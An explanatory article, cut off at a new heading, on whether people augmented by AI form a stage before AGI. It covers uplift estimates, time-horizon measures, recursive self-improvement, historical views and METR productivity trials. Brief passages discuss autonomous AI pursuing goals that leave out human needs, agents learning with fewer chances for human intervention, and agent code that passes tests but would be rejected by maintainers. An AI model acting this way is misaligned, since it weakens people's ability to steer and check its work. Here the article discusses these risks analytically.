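# Human augmentation as a stage between generative AI and artificial general intelligence

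## What the hypothesis claims

Some researchers expect generative AI, which produces text, code or images after training on large amounts of such material, to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by first making people more productive. They think the most important gains will be among people who build AI, whose faster work will then lead to more general systems.

An incident at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows the idea on a small scale. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, estimates that the same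 work would have taken two to three days without AI. To the extent that the repaired jobs helped to produce a better Claude, the engineer has a better assistant for the next fault. It is an open question whether enough gains of this kind would lead to AGI, and how much sooner it would arrive.

AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ and some researchers now score models against lists of human abilities. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra quoted that definition in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, while disputing policy writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met it. The word "autonomous" matters for human augmentation because a system that needs a person to direct it does not meet this definition, however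 much the two produce together.

### Augmentation and automation

Augmentation means that AI raises what a person can produce while the person still directs or does part of the work, whereas automation means that AI does the task with no human contribution. The work on the crashed training jobs was augmentation, since an engineer chose the problem and pointed Claude at it. The same model would be automating that work if it watched the cluster around the clock, opened its own investigations and installed its own fixes.

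Whether work counts as automation or augmentation also depends on the size of the task. Claude tested the settings alone, so that step was automation inside an augmented job. Anthropic ran a larger example in April 2026, when it gave a group of Claude agents (models that run code and use tools over many steps) an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, although the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment,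 so the work counts as automation if the task is a single experiment and as augmentation if it is the whole project.

The hypothesis concerns people who work with AI through a screen, in the tradition of the computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart. "Human augmentation" can also mean changing the body. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares implants with lab-grown brain tissue as ways for people to keep up with advancing AI. The hypothesis does not involve either of these, or genetic changes.

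Researchers call the size of the effect "uplift", the factor by which AI multiplies a person's or team's useful output. When Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent estimated an uplift of about 4 on the kinds of project they would have worked on without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

The hypothesis depends largely on what "useful" means. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. That is an enormous gain in speed, but the gain in value is harder to measure because Anthropic presents the fixes as work that nobody would otherwise have done. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, separates speed from value in its surveys. The questionnaire that METR (2026) published in May has one question about speed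 and three about the value of what people produce.

### Four readings

"The path to AGI runs through augmentation" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The most modest claim is about timing. It holds that before AGI arrives there is an augmentation stage, in which the main advances come from people working with AI and not from either alone. In an April 2026 essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks how far a sector's output would fall if all the humans, or all the machines, were removed. The two losses need not add up to 100%. Farming would probably lose well over 90% of its yield without machines and all of it without people, because each needs the other. Cotra judged that AI agents were clearly adding to productivity at AI companies, but that research would probably stop within weeks if the agents had to carry on alone, a combination that fits the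 augmentation stage.

The same test defines when the stage ends. Cotra names three milestones: adequacy, when removing the humans would no longer stop all output; parity, when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the humans; and supremacy, when removing the humans would speed progress up. Chess has reached supremacy. A human paired with a computer can draw against another computer by deferring to the machine on every move, and so adds nothing. Cotra guessed that AI research would reach adequacy in a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy a year after that, so the stage would last about five more years. Adequacy will be hard to spot, since no company would hand its research to AI as soon as the AI could barely manage it. The timing claim would be wrong if a laboratory reached AGI mainly through larger training runs, with little help from AI assistants,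 or if agents took over research so abruptly that there was no mixed period.

A stronger claim is that augmentation makes AGI arrive sooner. Nobody can observe how fast the same laboratories would have progressed with the same money and chips but no AI help. The claim would be supported if trials showed that AI makes researchers more productive and if capabilities also improved faster after laboratories adopted the tools, by more than extra computing power and staff could explain. It would count against the claim if progress stayed on its old trend despite heavy use of AI, or if larger budgets fully explained an acceleration. The records that could distinguish these cases are internal to companies. METR's evaluators saw such records for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence they had found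 most informative.

Some people make a still stronger claim, that neither people nor AI could reach AGI without the other. A single counterexample, such as agents that do the remaining research unaided, would refute this. Reaching AGI through augmentation would hardly confirm it, because another path might also have worked. The best support would be a specific obstacle that people and AI can overcome only together. Favaro and Clark describe a possible one, though they think it unlikely. The judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one may not come from more computing power and data, in which case progress would depend on a new idea on the scale of the Transformer, the architecture behind all current leading models. If people could find that idea only with AI's help, the claim would be much more plausible.

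Finally, a person with AI may already count as the first superhuman intelligence. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay predicted the technology for superhuman intelligence within thirty years and treated amplifying human intelligence as one route to it. A test of the claim would compare the pair with the best unaided people, and with the AI alone, on a wide range of cognitive tasks. If the pair wins only in a few fields, or if the AI does as well alone, the claim fails. The claim also depends on what counts as superhuman. A scholar with a library outperforms one without, and if every such advantage counts, people passed the threshold centuries ago. Even if the claim holds, it does not bring AGI any nearer, because AGI in the usual sense is a property of the AI alone.

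### The chain and its measures

The timing claim needs only a sequence of events. For augmentation to speed AGI up, a gain has to travel round a loop:

AI capability → a person's output → research output → AI progress → AI capability

The productivity gained from AI assistance can be lost at any step on the way to AGI. A researcher may save hours writing code but spend them checking it. A team may produce more code than it can use; Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as the volume grew. More research may yield little progress if experiments have to queue for computing power. The progress may also be too narrow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capability, such as skill at optimizing AI research benchmarks, from the broad capability that most economically valuable work requires. AI could rapidly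 speed up its own development through narrow skills alone and still not reach AGI, which is broad by definition.

Their model has fewer steps than the chain above but uses the same arithmetic. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, and multiply the elasticities around a loop to get its strength. If each of the four links had an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% rise in capability would return as a further rise of only about 0.6%.

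A randomized trial is the cleanest way to measure how AI affects a person's output. Researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get AI, then compare the time taken or the quality of the result. Without random assignment, people use AI on the tasks that suit it, so the comparison reflects their choice of tasks as well as the effect of AI. METR regards surveys as a flawed but useful complement, because they are cheap but respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

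The other end of the chain is the measurement of capability itself. A single benchmark becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. A capability index addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale, so that models from 2023 and 2026 can both be scored even if they share few tests. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based its estimate of the company's pace on the AECI. Such a scale is good for seeing whether a trend has changed, but a ten-point rise doesn't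 translate directly into hours saved or discoveries made.

Time horizon has more intuitive units. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent they fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task in human working time. One can write it as

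p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the curve passes through one half. With b equal to 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of thirty minutes. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of the leading models of early 2025 at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Favaro and Clark give about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, and a recent doubling time of roughly four months.

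METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work unattended, though people often read it that way. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The horizon is measured on tidy, self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, and it is imprecise. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. METR adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways.

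By mid-2026 the original tasks had become too easy to measure time horizons above 16 hours reliably. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models remain weaker on work that calls for judgement. For work inside companies, which is messier still, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from capability scores with the companies' own data. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

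That leaves AI progress, which for many purposes one can treat as growth in a single quantity:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles efficiency. Effective compute is the product of the two, so a laboratory that doubles its compute and triples its efficiency has six times as much. As a simple measure of efficiency gains, Cunningham and colleagues use the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on its basic task of predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year on average. They add that a fuller account would include what models can do beyond predicting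 text, and how the gain varies with scale. Augmented researchers have the most direct influence on efficiency, because they can find better algorithms, while training compute depends heavily on money, chips and electricity.

### Recursive self-improvement

Many writers call the whole loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they disagree about how strong it must be to qualify. A note by two METR researchers classifies their uses of the term. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy count any feedback from model capability to model improvement. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark require an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that Clark has elsewhere used the term for both a "maximalist" version,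 in which AI designs its successor alone, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds.

The distinction between broad and strict senses of recursive self-improvement (RSI) accounts for some apparent contradictions in the news. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to Anthropic's report that AI was helping to speed up AI research. OpenAI, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, wrote of "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that "we are not there yet". They can all be right, because an augmentation stage is RSI in the broad sense but not in the strict one, which rules out people doing part of the work.

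Taking people out of AI research does not guarantee that progress speeds up. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion". But in the model of Cunningham and colleagues, research that AI carries out entirely on its own can still slow down if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. They therefore set aside the term "intelligence explosion" and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

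## The arguments for and against an augmentation stage

### Licklider, Engelbart and Vinge

Five years before Good wrote of an intelligence explosion, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider made almost the same claim about timing that people make today. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but expected a "fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military problem-solving by themselves before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left fifteen to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

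Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. A fig tree needs a particular insect to pollinate it, and the insect's larvae need the fig for food. Such a partnership differs from an ordinary tool, which a person directs entirely, and from what Licklider called a "semi-automatic" system, in which people do whatever the designers tried and failed to automate. People in a semi-automatic system help the machine more than it helps them. An engineer who spends the day approving an AI's code could be its partner or could be filling a gap in the automation.

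In the partnership, people would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge results, "at least in the early years", while the computer did the routine work between decisions. Licklider had some evidence that the routine work took most of the time. In 1957 he recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then interpreted them in a few seconds. One person's diary is a weak sample, as Licklider admitted, but the figure implies a limit on how much a computer could speed up the work. If it did all the preparation instantly and the other 15% took as long as before, the work would go 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times faster. Licklider also noticed that he had chosen which problems to attempt based on the clerical effort they required, so better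 tools might change the choice of research as well as its speed.

The idea of a loop came two years later. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report from the Stanford Research Institute, proposed a laboratory for augmentation that would augment computer programmers first. Their material was already in a form that computers could handle, and anyone could check whether a finished program worked, which is harder with most other complex work. The last of Engelbart's nine reasons for choosing programmers was that the laboratory could use its own successes, because research on augmentation involves a lot of programming. The researchers would be making "better tools for a class to which they themselves belong".

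Engelbart planned to have four to six people work on improving their own work, using each improvement as a tool for making the next. He later recalled that this feedback was the first thing he called "bootstrapping". In a later stage of the plan, one group would keep improving the researchers' tools while another adapted the results for outside users.

Engelbart's loop was meant to produce more capable people, and he stressed that work could start without waiting for more intelligent computers. In today's hypothesis, AI is both the tool and the product of the loop. Engelbart also expected the gains to be so obvious that nobody would need to measure them carefully unless a year passed without any. That confidence now looks misplaced. METR found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, which is one reason Anthropic discounts its staff's estimates of uplift.

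The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge saw augmentation as an alternative to AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called it "intelligence amplification" and thought it a much easier road to superhuman intelligence, because the hardest development problems "have already been solved" in humans. He argued that building on people ought to be easier than working out what people are and then building a machine with all the same abilities. Large language models have weakened this argument, since developers trained them on human writing without first working out how human minds operate. Vinge's claim that advances in AI would often help amplify people, and vice versa, has held up better, and the augmentation hypothesis depends on it.

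### Forecasts from AI companies

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the loop central to his June 2025 forecast, *The Gentle Singularity*. Altman (2025) wrote that scientists had told him they were two or three times more productive than before AI, and that speeding up AI research was perhaps the most significant use of AI. He called the result "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) pointed out that Altman meant researchers using AI to build better AI, with full automation still to come.

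Altman also imagined doing a decade's research in a year, or even in a month. Those would be speed-ups of 10 and 120 times, far above the two or three times that scientists reported, and he doesn't explain in the essay how the smaller speed-up would grow into the larger ones. He does describe a separate loop, in which the economic value of AI pays for more data centres, which run more powerful AI. If that loop produced most of the progress, AGI could arrive with little help from augmented researchers.

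The start of such a period might be hard to notice. Fortune (2026) contrasts Altman's view with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects an unmistakable break when machine intelligence overtakes humanity. In Altman's view, the transformation begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal.

Favaro and Clark, in Anthropic's essay, are more explicit about what happens to the people. They describe three possible futures:

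- **The trend stalls.** Research judgement may not come from larger training runs, or chips and electricity may run short. Today's tools still spread through the economy, and a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000.
- **Efficiency gains compound.** AI does most of AI development, while people set research directions and judge results. A company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.
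- **AI builds its own successors.** The supply of computing power and the speed of finding more efficient algorithms set the pace. People mostly oversee and check a "virtual lab" that AI runs.

Favaro and Clark consider a stall unlikely because no capability they can measure has levelled off so far. They think the evidence points towards compounding gains under human direction, which would be the augmentation stage on a very large scale. A stall would also leave people working with AI, perhaps for decades, but it would not lead to AGI. Favaro and Clark do not estimate how long people would go on choosing the directions before AI could build its successors alone, so their forecast, like Licklider's, does not establish how long the stage would last.

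### Co-improvement as a recommendation

Predicting that people and AI will build AGI together is different from advising them to. Engelbart's report was mostly advice, and it closed with a plea to researchers and their funders. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), a position paper by two researchers at Meta, is the fullest recent case for taking this approach. They want laboratories to train AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors, and to build benchmarks for that skill. At present the skill develops as a by-product of general progress, whereas coding ability, they note, improved after developers put a lot of effort into it. Foerster also co-wrote *The AI Scientist*, a 2024 paper on the rival approach of fully automated discovery.

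Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to be faster because AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself unaided, and because people and AI are good at different things. They also believe that important new paradigms are still missing. Earlier paradigms combined new data with a new method, such as the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures with the AlexNet neural network, or web text with the Transformer. Researchers tried many approaches that failed before they found each combination, so faster research should shorten the search for the next one. This is a good argument for using AI's help but a weaker one for partnership over automation, since agents working alone could also work through failed approaches quickly, and the paper has no experiment comparing the two.

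Their case for safety is that people who take part in every step can see where the research is going and steer it. An autonomous system with the goal of "solving AI" might pursue a version of that goal that leaves out human needs. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative*, a June 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, gives a related reason. Developers usually train AI as if the world were a fixed source of feedback, but the world changes once people start using the system. The paper concludes that cooperation has to be part of the design. Vinge had hoped to reach a similar conclusion about amplification but could not. He worried that amplified individuals would form a "rather sinister elite", and that humans have an evolved taste for deadly competition that a mind built from scratch might lack.

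Weston and Foerster's view of where co-improvement ends also contains some tension. They expect it to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself, and they expect AI eventually to surpass people by a large margin on every task. Yet they want people to remain "a necessary, but maximally augmented" part of all decision-making. Both can be true only if people are necessary for some reason other than skill, such as a law that requires their consent. Any safety benefit would then depend on the progress that people and AI had made together on methods of control or institutions before the AI stopped needing help.

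Jack Clark doubts that the world will go this way. In *Import AI 437*, an issue of his newsletter, he called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. He asked whether researchers who saw automated AI research coming were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist", and answered "Perhaps". He questioned the feasibility of the partnership without disputing the claim that it would be safer. His doubt is consistent with his own essay for Anthropic if the period of human direction turns out to be brief.

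The advice depends heavily on the claim about speed. If co-improvement is the fastest route, competition should push companies towards it with little urging. If it is slower, the safety benefit has to be worth the delay, and a company that accepts the delay needs some assurance that its rivals will too. Someone who wants AGI to arrive later could also accept the forecast but reject the advice, out of worry about tools that speed up AGI's builders. Anthropic itself wants the world to have the option of a verified pause.

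### The case in four premises

Behind the forecasts is an argument with four premises:

1. AI raises the output of skilled people.
2. The people who build AI are among them.
3. More output from those people brings AGI nearer.
4. People remain necessary to the work until AGI arrives, or nearly until then.

Randomized trials can test the first premise directly, but the second does not follow from it. A tool may help an average programmer with an unfamiliar task and do little for an expert working on a system they know well. Engelbart chose programmers because it is easy to check whether a program runs, but much of AI research consists of deciding which program to write, and there is no quick way to check that decision. The trials therefore have to include frontier researchers working on tasks they would have chosen anyway.

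To support the third premise, Anthropic borrows Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, and AI is good at that kind of work. On this view, a laboratory could make a lot of progress by executing ordinary ideas very quickly. But the essay also says that large-scale progress depends mostly on "tools and resources", which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how soon the results come back. If computing power is scarcer than research labour, faster researchers will mostly add experiments to the queue. The relevant measurement is how much AI progress changes when research labour grows and computing power does not.

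The first three premises are enough to support the claim that augmentation makes AGI arrive sooner. The fourth is needed to show that this period of faster work is a stage on the way to AGI. Without it, AI might help researchers for a while, then make the main advances and finish the work without them.

The first and fourth premises pull against each other, because the same gains in capability that make AI more helpful also leave less for people to do. Licklider's ceiling shows how. Suppose that AI does a share *a* of the work in no time at all, and that people do the rest at their old pace. Then

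speed-up = 1 / (1 − a)

When AI does 85% of the work, the work goes 6.7 times faster. At 95% it goes 20 times faster, and at 99% it goes 100 times faster. At 100% the formula sets no limit on the speedup, and no people are left to augment. Most of the gain therefore comes just before the stage ends. Real research would not follow this curve exactly, because experiments take time to run and the last few tasks may be the hardest to hand over. Still, a modest speedup early in the stage is only weak evidence that later speedups will be modest.

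Anthropic makes a similar argument for the case where Claude never develops good research judgement. If people spend their time setting direction, which is a "single-digit fraction" of the work, each of them can steer far more of it. If that fraction is 5%, each person could steer up to twenty times as much work, provided that the laboratory has enough computing power and the staff can make sense of the results. Anthropic has already found it hard to make sense of the results, since its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

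### Whether more computing power would be enough

A laboratory might reach AGI simply by training larger models for longer, regardless of how productive its researchers are. The best-known support for this view is a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's summary of Sutton's "bitter lesson", the biggest leaps in AI came from systems that used massive computing power and little built-in human knowledge. Researchers who tried to build their own intuitions into the algorithms eventually lost out.

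The lesson concerns what researchers should build into a system. Researchers were still needed to find the general methods that could use so much computing power. The pairs of data and method that Weston and Foerster list are examples. More computing power also lets augmented researchers run more experiments.

Even if more computing power alone would be enough to reach AGI, better research could bring it sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute and that training compute grows fourfold each year. Without better algorithms, that takes about five years. If algorithmic efficiency also grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, roughly the average rate for matching GPT-2 since 2019, effective compute grows tenfold a year and the wait is three years. If augmenting researchers with AI doubled that factor of 2.5 to five, the wait would fall by another eight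 months, to about two years and four months.

The dispute therefore depends on how much of the growth in capability comes from computing power alone. The direct test is to train an old method with a modern amount of computing power and see how far it falls short of a modern model. If the shortfall is small, augmented researchers have little to contribute. A large shortfall would call for a further comparison to measure how much of the improvement in methods came from AI's help, since researchers were improving algorithms long before they had AI assistants.

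### Whether AI could learn without people

Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of the game-playing system AlphaGo, have since proposed a way for AI to learn without relying on people as teachers. Current language models learn largely from human writing and human ratings. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that the best human data is running out and cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. Ratings are also limiting because, if an expert scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the AI never learns that an idea the expert disliked would have worked.

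They want agents to learn instead from the consequences of their actions, over months or years, with "grounded" rewards such as a student's exam results or the measured strength of a new material. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

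Systems that learn from experience succeeded earlier at chess, Go and video games, but they did not progress to open-ended problems, where it is unclear what to reward. Silver and Sutton believe that agents can now tackle such problems because they can act in the real world and draw on many measurable signals there. Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company's first funding round was reportedly around a billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

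The best reply is that people can still do AI research even if they no longer supply most of the training data. Silver and Sutton say that today's technology is a sufficient foundation "with appropriately chosen algorithms", and they expect the AI community to produce more innovations as it pursues their agenda. Those researchers can use AI assistants in their work. Users also keep a role in guiding the system. Someone might ask to get fitter, and the system would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the reward according to how satisfied the person was. Silver and Sutton write that a small amount of human data could in this way guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

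The reply is weaker if the agents learn AI research itself from experience. The speed of a training run and the score of the resulting model are both grounded signals, so an agent could practise on them much as AlphaProof practised on proofs. The agents might then choose the algorithms too. People would also have less say over what the agents did. Weston and Foerster quote Silver and Sutton's admission that learning from experience leaves "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene".

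Two measurements would help here. The first is how much capability an agent gains from more experience while the amount of human work, by both researchers and raters, stays fixed. The second is whether skills an agent learns on problems with clear rewards carry over to problems without them. If the skills do not carry over, people would still have to make the judgements for which no good reward exists.

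### Whether companies would rather automate

A company that can replace a task's human workers may have little reason to make them more productive. Vinge thought every advance in automation offered such a compelling competitive advantage that outlawing it would only ensure that someone else achieved it first. Weston and Foerster say the leading laboratories are clearly aiming for self-improving AI despite knowing the risks. Anthropic shows this pressure in practice. Code review was a bottleneck there, and an automated reviewer now checks every proposed change. The company ran the reviewer on its past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

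Replacing people is not always the cheaper choice, though. A simple condition describes when a company gains by keeping a person involved:

reduction in the chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of the person + cost of the delay

If a failed training run would waste $1 million, a human check that costs $2,000 in wages and $3,000 in idle machines pays for itself when it lowers the chance of failure by more than half a percentage point. Licklider gave a reason why such checks might remain worth their cost for a long time. People handle the situations that nobody programmed for, and although each of these is improbable, their combined probability is often too large to ignore.

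Progress in AI can both weaken and strengthen the case for keeping a person involved. More reliable AI leaves fewer errors for a person to catch, and with faster AI, each hour spent waiting for a person holds up more work. But as companies give AI larger jobs, a single error may also do more damage. Comparing AI alone with AI working with a person on the same tasks would show which effect is larger, if the comparison counted wages and delay as well as the quality of the result.

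The preference for automation weakens the recommendation to pursue an augmentation stage more than the forecast that one will occur. A company that tries to automate its research and falls short ends up with one of Licklider's semi-automatic systems, in which people do what the AI cannot. If the main advances still need those people, this is an augmentation stage even though nobody aimed for it. It would probably be worse for them than co-improvement, because the company would be trying to remove them and would have little interest in training AI to work with them.

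### Whether the stage would last long enough to matter

Someone could accept all of this and still think that the stage will be over too soon to make a difference. Its effect depends on its pace as well as its length. If AI progress runs at *u* times its ordinary pace for *T* years, it covers *uT* years of ordinary progress, so AGI arrives earlier by

time saved = (u − 1) × T

If Cotra's guess of about five more years is right, progress at one and a half times the ordinary pace would bring AGI forward by two and a half years. One year at that pace would bring it forward by only six months, while one year at ten times the ordinary pace would bring it forward by nine years. Here *u* is the pace of AI progress as a whole, which may be much lower than the uplift for a single researcher. The uplift from AI probably grows as people do a smaller share of the work, so the last months of the stage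 could matter more than the years before them.

For the recommendation, the stage's length in calendar time matters more. Weston and Foerster want people to use the stage to develop safety methods and guide the research, and some of that work depends on people understanding and agreeing to things, which AI may not speed up much. A stage that brought AGI nine years closer in one year would strongly support the forecast but might leave people almost no time to follow the recommendation.

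How well AI improves other AI without help is a useful sign of how quickly the augmentation stage might end. PostTrainBench measures one part of this work by giving an AI agent a model with public weights to improve through further training. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that the best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 44.7% in August 2026. Locus, a system from the company Intology that runs on Claude Opus 5, holds the record. With more computing power, Locus trained models that collectively outperformed the version of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that its developers had tuned for release.

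The same results suggest that engineering around the model still matters. Opus 5 scored 34.1% without Locus, so the surrounding software accounted for almost a quarter of the record score. PostTrainBench also gives the agent its goal. Better scores show that AI needs less help to train a model, but a laboratory that automated all of that work could still depend on people to decide which models and experiments are worth the computing power.

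## How AI changes one person's output and ability

The path from AI assistance to AGI starts with one skilled person doing one task. The gain is the time the task would have taken without AI, minus the time the person spends explaining it to the AI and dealing with the result. Sometimes there is no gain.

### Where the time goes

On a typical task, the person specifies what they want and waits while the AI generates an answer. They then check the answer and repair whatever is wrong with it. On average,

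time with AI = specifying + waiting + checking + (chance of failure × time to repair)

Suppose a programmer could fix a bug by hand in 60 minutes. Explaining the bug to an AI takes 10 minutes, the AI works for 5, and checking its fix takes another 10. If the fix is good, the programmer has saved 35 minutes. If it is useless, the programmer has lost 25 minutes and must still fix the bug by hand. The AI saves time on average only if it fails on fewer than 58% of such bugs.

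An expert on the program might fix the same bug in 20 minutes, so AI would save them no time. Experts also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so they either spend longer explaining it to the AI or get an answer that ignores it. A newcomer has more to gain from the AI's answer but is less able to check it.

Automated tests catch only some of the failures. METR's *Notes* includes a March 2026 finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

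### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known trial of these drawbacks is dated because it tested the AI of early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of open-source software, which anyone can read and modify. The developers listed 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, in projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not appear more productive by splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

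Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists a 38% cut.

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Waiting took only 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9%. Unreliable answers may have slowed them more, since the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. If the AI failed 56% of the time on the 60-minute bug, it would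 save less than two minutes on average, though a real task usually involves many suggestions.

The evidence favoured five of 20 possible explanations for the slowdown: overconfidence in AI, the developers' familiarity with their code, the size and age of the projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The slowdown was larger on tasks that the developers knew better. The trial had only 16 participants, so such comparisons are suggestive at best. It does not rule out large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

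METR started a second trial in August 2025, as developers were taking up agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February, METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

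METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

When developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial understates the gain. For example, if ten tasks each take an hour by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, it saves 26% overall. If the developer holds back those two, the trial measures a saving of 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger than the trial showed, but it cannot determine from the data how much larger.

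Time savings are also hard to measure when developers run several agents at once. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes briefing an agent, works on something else for 50 minutes, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. If the task takes an hour by hand, using AI makes it take 17% longer from start to finish but cuts the developer's own work on it by two thirds. Some participants told METR that this made it hard to report their time. Randomly assigning developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI would stop people from holding back tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

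### From faster tasks to finished products

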